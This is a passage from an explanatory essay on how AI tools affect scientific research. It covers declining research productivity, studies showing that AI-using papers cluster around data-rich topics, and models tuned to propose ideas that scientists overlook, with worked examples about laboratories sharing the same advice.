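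Nicholas Bloom's group found research productivity falling across a range of fields and put the decline for the American economy as a whole at about 5.3 percent a year, according to MIT Technology Review. At that rate, research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort in that time to keep growing at the same rate. For seeds, the decline was around 5 percent a year, so even the field that gave economists the idea of a "method of inventing" needs more and more research for each further percentage gain in yield.

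Research productivity in computer chips fell by 6.8 percent a year, and doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chip designers have long used each generation of computers to design the next, which makes chips an important precedent for the idea that AI will speed up its own improvement. This practice helped sustain very fast growth for decades, but growth did not keep accelerating, and people had to supply much of the extra effort. The comparison is imperfect because chip-design software left most decisions to engineers, while forecasts of runaway progress assume that machines will make all of them.

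### What the past can predict about AI

The steady growth in these figures could mean either that automating research does little for progress or that automation offset a rise in difficulty. Suppose research gets 8 percent less productive each year because the easier problems are gone, while new tools make researchers 3 percent more productive each year. Research productivity then falls by about 5 percent a year, the same as if difficulty rose more slowly and the tools were useless. But in the first case, after 40 years the tools would have made researchers more than three times as productive as they would otherwise have been (1.03 to the power of 40 is 3.26).

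National statistics can't distinguish between these explanations, but comparing early adopters with late ones sometimes can. Economists can do this for hybrid corn, which reached different states at different times. But nearly every large drug company adopted screening at about the same time, so it is very hard to tell how many drugs the industry would have found without it. Economists who want to measure the effect of AI should therefore start recording which laboratories adopt proposing systems, and when, before nearly all of them have.

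People also remember a biased selection of cases. Hybrid corn is famous because it succeeded, and Eroom's law because the contrast was so striking. Few people outside plant breeding have heard of mutation breeding, which has used radiation or chemicals since the 1920s to create random changes in seeds. It has contributed to more than 3,000 plant varieties, including grapefruit and barley that sold very well, but it hasn't transformed agriculture. A fair list of invention methods would probably include many such moderate successes, and would be a better basis for predicting AI's effect than the two or three best-known examples.

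The older discovery programs are also a weak precedent because they were built for narrow tasks. DENDRAL could not read a biology paper, and Adam could not have switched from yeast to batteries. Language models can work in almost any field without experts writing rules for each one, which removes the obstacle that held back most of the earlier programs. Forecasts based on those programs could therefore be badly wrong. In mathematics, for example, AM rediscovered elementary arithmetic and stopped, while current models have solved problems that specialists had worked on for decades. Extrapolating from drug screening is safer in fields that still depend on the same cell and animal tests, because a more general program does not make those tests more predictive.

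As with business computing, a large effect could follow a slow start. Scannell compares AI in drug discovery with electricity in American factories, an analogy borrowed from the physician and writer David Shaywitz. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power to each machine, and productivity hardly changed. The large gains came over the next 20 or 30 years, as owners rebuilt their factories around small motors at each workstation. Scannell suspects that many biotech companies that call themselves AI-native have so far added AI without reorganizing their work around it, and that nobody knows what the rebuilt laboratory will look like. One possibility, based on Scannell and Bosley's model, is a laboratory that replaces some of its fast protein screens with slower tests on human tissue and uses AI to choose the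 few molecules worth testing this way.

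## Whether AI proposals narrow or widen what gets researched

Screening robots drew drug researchers towards targets that robots could test, and AI systems that propose research steps could similarly draw scientists towards questions that models can answer. One view is that these systems narrow research by favouring fields with plenty of data, projects that are likely to work and ideas that resemble one another. The opposite view is that they widen it, because a model that draws on many literatures can connect findings that no single specialist knows.

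Both could be right, because each laboratory can study a wider range of topics while the field as a whole studies a narrower one. Suppose ten laboratories each study a different topic. An AI system then helps each of them take on three topics, but recommends the same three to all of them. Each laboratory now studies three topics instead of one, but the field has gone from ten topics to three.

### The range of topics in published science

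In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) measured the range of research across whole fields. They analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They used a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, 310,957 papers (0.75 percent) that used AI. On a sample, the model's labels agreed well with those of human experts.

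A second model turned each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. The researchers then drew batches of AI papers and batches of other papers, and measured how wide a region each batch covered. The typical AI batch was 4.63 percent narrower than the typical batch of other papers. AI papers covered a narrower region in all six disciplines and in more than 70 percent of the 200-plus subfields.

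Hao and colleagues compared the range of topics in AI papers with the range in other papers. They didn't compare science with and without AI, so their description of AI as shrinking the range of topics that scientists study goes further than their measurement. Adding AI papers on a narrow set of topics doesn't narrow science as a whole unless scientists give up other topics to write them. Fewer than one paper in a hundred uses AI, so the effect so far is probably very small.

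The study found that scientists used AI disproportionately on topics with abundant data, which helps explain why AI papers cluster. A topic's funding and the influence of its earlier papers made almost no difference. As AI spreads, questions about the origins of natural phenomena could therefore lose out, because data on them are often scarce.

Scientists also have career reasons to work where data is plentiful. Those who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. Some of this gap probably reflects which scientists adopt AI, but AI users still had an advantage over non-users with similar early careers.

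Hao and colleagues also found signs of duplicated work. Papers that cite the same AI paper cite one another 22 percent less often than papers that cite the same non-AI paper. Most papers that don't cite each other are about different subjects, but some pairs are extremely similar, as if two groups had done nearly the same work without knowing it. But the papers that cite an AI paper also cover a range of topics 3.46 percent wider than those that cite a non-AI paper, so AI papers may cluster around a few subjects and still be useful in many others.

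Hao and colleagues acknowledge that the study cannot show that AI caused the clustering. A large new dataset could both encourage the use of AI and attract many scientists who would have come even without AI.

The study also mostly covers AI used as a research tool. The most common methods in its AI papers include support vector machines and convolutional neural networks, which scientists typically use to classify or predict things. A geologist who uses one to sort images of rocks has already chosen the question. The results for language models are preliminary, and the study misses any scientist who got an idea from a chatbot and didn't mention it. It is therefore fairly good evidence that AI papers cluster where data are plentiful, but weak evidence about systems that choose what to study.

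### Asking AI for research ideas

A more direct test is to look at what AI systems propose. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), scientists rated hypotheses related to their own published papers for novelty, feasibility of testing and likelihood of being true. Some of the hypotheses came from the papers and others from AI.

Ratings like these can show whether an AI system gives one scientist a new idea, but not whether it gives everyone the same kind of idea. A hundred chemists could each rate the same suggestion as novel without knowing that the others had received it too. To measure narrowing, researchers would also have to check whether the AI's proposals are more alike than those that scientists write for the same questions.

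Scientists ask chatbots for research questions less often than they ask for other help with ideas. According to Zhidongxi's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), the OpenAI study of academic scientists found that they asked ChatGPT to propose research questions in about 23 percent of their messages about ideas. They asked it to refine an idea they already had in 36 percent, and gave it a specific question to work on in 35 percent.

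Elisabeth Bik, a research-integrity consultant, worries that this use of AI could concentrate research on the same popular topics, as Xu Yue (2026) reports in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*. Chris Liao, who co-wrote the OpenAI study, considers it an open question how many of the AI's ideas reach published papers and what wider effect they have. Without that number, we can't tell how much similar proposals have narrowed actual research.

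### Broader agendas and safer projects

In a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, about half of the scientists said that AI encouraged them to choose safer projects. But most also reported greater ambition, broader research agendas and better access to insights from other disciplines.

Mihai Codreanu, one of the survey's leaders, told Gamble that AI can help scientists bring together literature from several disciplines, which could inspire a broader and more ambitious agenda. A researcher might find a method in another field and see how to use it. But AI also makes the more obvious work faster, and so more attractive to a researcher choosing a project.

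The wording of the questions may also explain part of the contrast. Scientists answered the question about safer projects for their own work, but the one about ambition and broader agendas for their field. People may judge their own recent choices better than they judge changes across a whole field, which is a reason to give more weight to the answers about safer projects. But a safer project isn't necessarily worse. If the battery team drops an additive because a model correctly predicts that it will decompose, the team's work becomes both safer and better. The survey doesn't distinguish this from dropping an uncertain project that could have led to a new kind of electrolyte.

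### Models that follow the crowd or avoid it

The sociologist James Evans, one of Hao's co-authors, has also helped build a system intended to widen the range of research. *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (Sourati and Evans, 2023) describes models that can predict what scientists will study next or propose what they are likely to overlook.

The models start from a network that links each paper to its authors and to the materials and properties it mentions. A program takes random walks through this network. It might start at ferroelectricity, a kind of electric polarisation that a voltage can reverse, then pick a random paper about it, one of that paper's authors, another paper by that author, and a material from the second paper. This imitates how a scientist might connect the property to the material, by remembering earlier work or talking to a colleague. If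 many walks link a property to a material, scientists are likely to think of testing that material for that property.

A second program treats each walk as a sentence, learns which materials and properties tend to appear together, and ranks the materials by how close they are to a given property. Using only papers from before 2001, Sourati and Evans picked 50 materials for each of three energy-related properties and checked which ones scientists had reported as discoveries by the end of 2018. On average, their picks were correct about twice as often as those of a model trained only on the text of abstracts.

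The difference was even larger for COVID-19. Two versions of the model chose treatments and vaccines using research from before the pandemic, and 36 and 38 percent of their choices had entered clinical trials by the end of 2020, compared with 10 percent for the text-only model. Because drugs enter trials when people think they are worth testing, this is good evidence that the models can predict which drugs will attract scientists' attention, but not which drugs work.

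To find what scientists overlook, Sourati and Evans give each candidate two scores. One is plausibility, based on how closely the literature relates the material to the property. The other is distance, based on how many steps through shared authors separate the two. A setting called β (beta), which runs from −1 to 1, determines how the scores combine. A simple formula that works this way is

score = (1 − |β|) × plausibility + β × distance

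where |β| is the size of β without its sign. A negative β favours ideas that scientists are likely to have anyway, and a positive β favours ideas they are likely to miss. At zero the formula ignores the scientists and uses plausibility alone. The table applies it to three invented additives.

| Additive | Plausibility | Distance | Score at β = −0.25 | Score at β = 0 | Score at β = 0.25 | Score at β = 1 |
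|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Overlooked | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Absurd | 0.1 | 1.0 | −0.18 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The familiar additive ranks first when β is zero or negative, and the overlooked one ranks first when β is modestly positive. When β is 1, plausibility has no effect on the ranking, so the absurd one ranks first.

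As Sourati and Evans raised β, fewer of the model's proposals appeared in later papers, and those that did generally took longer to appear. For about 45 percent of the properties, they could estimate the proposals' quality from theory, for instance by calculating how well a material should turn heat into electricity. The estimated quality did not fall much until β reached about 0.4, and for some properties it rose above the average for published discoveries. The most promising values of β were usually between 0.2 and 0.3.

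Quality did not fall as soon as the model moved away from the candidates scientists choose, as it should have if those were already the best. This suggests that scientists cluster around the same ideas and leave good ones nearby unexplored. Sourati and Evans (2022), in *Complementary artificial intelligence designed to augment human discovery*, connect this approach to the wisdom of crowds, which depends on people having different information and judging independently.

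But the estimates came from theory, not from experiments on the proposed materials, so the widening effect is promising but untested in practice. Scientists may have avoided a candidate because it is toxic, costs too much to make or failed in an unpublished test, and the calculations would not account for any of these reasons. A laboratory could test the effect by making 50 materials chosen at β = 0 and 50 chosen at β = 0.25, then comparing how many in each group have the property.

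Training on published papers therefore doesn't have to narrow research, because the same records can produce advice that follows the crowd or avoids it, depending on how people set up the model. Sourati and Evans warn that a model set to predict scientists' next moves could become a "scoop-machine" that lets some researchers take discoveries others were about to make.

### Predictions that come true because people follow them

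A system that recommends research also needs some standard of what is worth doing. *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, a philosophy preprint by Khosrowi, argues that developers often slip from predicting what scientists will study to recommending it. Scientists' choices depend partly on funding, ties between institutions and which results journals prefer to publish. A model that predicts those choices accurately has to pick up these influences. If it then recommends whatever it predicts, scientists may mistake a well-funded topic for a valuable one.

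Choosing what to predict also involves a judgement about what matters. A model trained to predict citations will tend to favour popular subjects, while one trained to predict surprise may favour results that fit poorly with existing theory and attract little funding. Khosrowi makes the same objection to models that favour ideas nobody else would pursue, since that alone doesn't make an idea worth pursuing.

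The predictions can also be self-fulfilling. If a system predicts that a topic will grow, scientists who read the prediction may start working on that topic and make it grow. Tests on old papers avoid this problem because the scientists who wrote them never saw the predictions. Once scientists use the system, however, its predictions could be accurate because it assesses research well or just because people follow its recommendations.

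Suppose 100 laboratories each test either a lithium or a sodium additive, and every test has a 5 percent chance of success. If a system recommends lithium and 90 laboratories follow the advice while 10 test sodium, lithium will produce 4.5 successes on average and sodium 0.5. Journals mostly publish successes, so a model trained on the next year's papers would have about nine times as many lithium successes in its data and few of the failures, and it may recommend lithium even more strongly. The error would be easy to avoid if the laboratories published their failures, because the success rates for the two additives would be the same on average.

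Self-fulfilling predictions distort counts of papers and citations much more than the results of a well-run experiment, because recommending an additive can make it popular without affecting whether it works. Khosrowi distinguishes five effects an AI system can have on research. It can speed up work that people would have done anyway, lead them to good projects they would have missed, lead them to bad ones, draw them away from good ones or keep them from bad ones. However, a laboratory's hit rate doesn't account for the good projects it gave up, because nobody ran those experiments.

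One solution would be for people to set the goals and let the system look for the best way to reach them. But Khosrowi points out that researchers often discover what they value only during the work, as the battery team did when its cells swelled in summer heat. Users can partly deal with this by revising their instructions, since Co-Scientist and similar systems accept detailed goals and constraints.

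People also follow fashions and funding, so this bias is not unique to machines. Khosrowi replies that automation spreads it across many more decisions. A senior scientist's mistaken preference influences a few dozen colleagues, while a popular AI system's could influence thousands of laboratories at once. But a developer can correct a known bias in one system far more easily than funders can change the habits of thousands of scientists.

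### When every laboratory gets the same advice

Good advice can make a field less likely to succeed if everyone receives the same advice. Suppose 100 laboratories can each test one candidate. Without AI, each picks a different candidate with an independent 2 percent chance of success. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87 percent

An AI system then finds a candidate with a 10 percent chance and recommends it to all of them. Each laboratory is five times as likely to test a candidate that works, but the chance that any of them succeeds falls to 10 percent. The table also shows two other arrangements.

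| What the laboratories test | Chance that at least one candidate works |
|---|---|
| 100 different candidates, each with a 2% chance | 87% |
| The same candidate, with a 10% chance | 10% |
| One tests the 10% candidate and 99 test different 2% candidates | 88% |
| Each picks at random from the same list of 100 candidates, each with a 2% chance | 72% |

This case is extreme, because real laboratories never all test the same candidate. A few repeated tests are also useful because they catch mistakes. The 100 candidates may not be independent. If they all depend on the same theory of the electrode film, a mistake in the theory would make them all fail, and the chance of at least one success would be below 87 percent.

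It would be technically easy for the system to assign different candidates to different laboratories, and the last row of the table shows that even random choice from a shared list recovers most of the benefit. But each laboratory wants to work on the candidate with a 10 percent chance.

How many laboratories crowd onto the same candidate depends on what they gain from a success. Suppose only the first to succeed benefits, and 100 equally fast laboratories test a candidate that has a 10 percent chance of working. Each then has a 0.1 percent chance of winning, and any of them would do better to test a different candidate alone, even one with a 2 percent chance. Competition would spread the laboratories out until only about five were testing the best candidate, provided they knew what the others were doing. They may not know, because an AI system usually gives its advice in private. Laboratories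 also have good reason to follow the common advice if later successes are rewarded too, as when every battery maker needs a formula of its own or every scientist who works on a popular topic gets published.

An AI company could see when many customers ask similar questions, but it has little reason to give some of them a weaker proposal. A customer who found out would probably switch to a rival, and laboratories may not want their questions to affect what others receive. According to WKMS (2026), Evans called scientists' shared reliance on AI for research directions a "public goods problem", meaning that each scientist gains from it while science as a whole loses.

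An organisation that benefits whichever laboratory succeeds has much more reason to spread the candidates across laboratories. A charity that funds research on a rare disease wants a treatment and may not care which of its grant holders finds it. A drug company with ten teams and a government agency that funds battery research are in a similar position. Such a funder could ask a system for a ranked list and offer separate grants for different parts of it. Laboratories testing lower-ranked candidates would be less likely to succeed, so the funder would also have to reward well-run tests that fail.

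### How direction affects later progress

A field that concentrates on safe questions can speed up for several years and then slow down. Suppose the battery team can either improve its present electrolyte or develop a different one. With the present electrolyte, the battery keeps 70 percent of its capacity in winter and can never keep more than 80 percent. With the new one, it would start at 50 percent but could reach 95. Each year of work on either electrolyte closes a fifth of the gap between its current percentage and its maximum.

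| Years of work | Present electrolyte | New electrolyte |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 50% |
| 1 | 72% | 59% |
| 2 | 74% | 66% |
| 3 | 75% | 72% |
| 4 | 76% | 77% |
| 5 | 77% | 80% |

A company that compares its present electrolyte with the new one after three years will choose the present one, although the new one overtakes it a year later. A model trained on past results would probably favour the present electrolyte too, because it has far more data on it. The company would see steady gains and might never learn that the new electrolyte would have done better.

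Hao and colleagues call this pattern collective hill-climbing. Scientists crowd into one popular area of research and may never look for a more promising one. Hao and colleagues accept that the crowding also has benefits, because more people repeat and extend the same results, which can bring practical solutions sooner.

Low-risk research can also help the search for something new. If AI quickly brings the existing electrolyte close to its limit of 80 percent, the team will run out of easy gains and have reason to try a different approach sooner. Profits from the better cell could pay for the riskier project. Whether narrowing slows progress in the long run therefore depends partly on whether people switch to new approaches when the gains shrink.

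Researchers have measured the clustering of AI papers and asked scientists about safer projects, but nobody has measured whether these trends reduce later breakthroughs, so that claim is still a conjecture. Hao's study offers one way to test it, because in some subfields the AI papers were no narrower than the rest. Researchers could follow those subfields and the others for ten years and compare how many new methods and materials came into use, after allowing for differences in funding and data. They would also need to account for how each subfield was doing before it adopted AI, since scientists may have adopted AI first in fields that were already running out of new questions.

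Hao and colleagues want AI to help scientists collect new kinds of data instead of mainly analysing what they already have, because major discoveries have most often followed new ways of observing nature. The battery team, for example, could use AI to design a sensor that shows the film forming on the electrode at minus 20 degrees. With those measurements, the team might find explanations that it could not have found by ranking known additives.
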